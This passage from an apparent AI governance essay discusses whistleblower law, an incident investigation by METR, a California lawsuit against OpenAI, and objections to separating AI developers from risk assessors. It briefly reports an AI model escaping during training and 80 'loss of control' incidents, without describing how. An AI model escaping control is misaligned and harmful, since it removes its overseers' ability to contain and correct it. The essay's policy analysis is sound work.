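| Fixed requirements that no calculation can waive | Developers can change their own rules on frontier training | No |

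California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators, so it may not protect someone who takes a concern to Apollo or METR. The EU bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but those bans do not cover a model that escapes during training.

To investigate the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. An independent board could have demanded the records and spent months analyzing them. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller information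 about serious incidents.

California sued OpenAI in November. The attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it is a poor substitute for an investigator whose job is to find causes, because it gives the company a strong reason to admit as little as possible.

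### Objections to strict separation

The people who understand a system best are usually those who build it. If outsiders wrote every risk assessment, they would miss things that engineers know from daily work, such as which alerts staff ignore. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases written in-house for this reason. Jackson and colleagues add that technical choices in AI risk models are closely tied to governance questions, such as who builds the models and how much the builders disclose.

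This argument is a good reason not to keep assessors and engineers apart, but a weak reason to let the developer set the limit and approve its own result. A developer's staff can write the estimate, outsiders can question them in private, and someone else can decide whether the answer is good enough. Giving evaluators the same access as employees makes the questioning easier. Rotating evaluators between companies would make them less likely to defer to a developer, though they would lose some knowledge. More access also creates more places where secrets can leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026 and believes that neither exposed sensitive information.

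A harder objection is that AI risk estimates may be too inaccurate for a regulator to enforce a numerical limit. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical methods assume engineers can identify most failures in advance, which is doubtful for a general-purpose model. Suppose estimates are unbiased on a logarithmic scale and 95 per cent of them fall within a factor of 100 of the true risk. A regulator enforcing a limit would then reject about a third of systems whose true risk was three times below it, and approve about a third of those whose true risk was three times above it. If 95 per cent of estimates fell within a factor of ten, the regulator would still be wrong about one in six of these systems. Developers with an interest in the result would skew the errors towards approval.

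Nuclear regulators dealt with this by waiting 23 years between publishing the first full estimate of reactor risk, in 1975, and issuing general guidance on using such calculations to approve changes to a plant, in 1998. A trial period may also encourage honesty, since banks reported more honestly on the German loans when nothing depended on the figures. But developers may take less care over an estimate that has no consequences, and 23 years is a long time in a field where Anthropic's rating of its own models changed within two months.

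Poor estimates are no reason to delay the other features. An investigator can establish how a model escaped, and a regulator can require reports of near misses or ban internet access during training, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Reports and investigations would also supply some of the data the estimates now lack.
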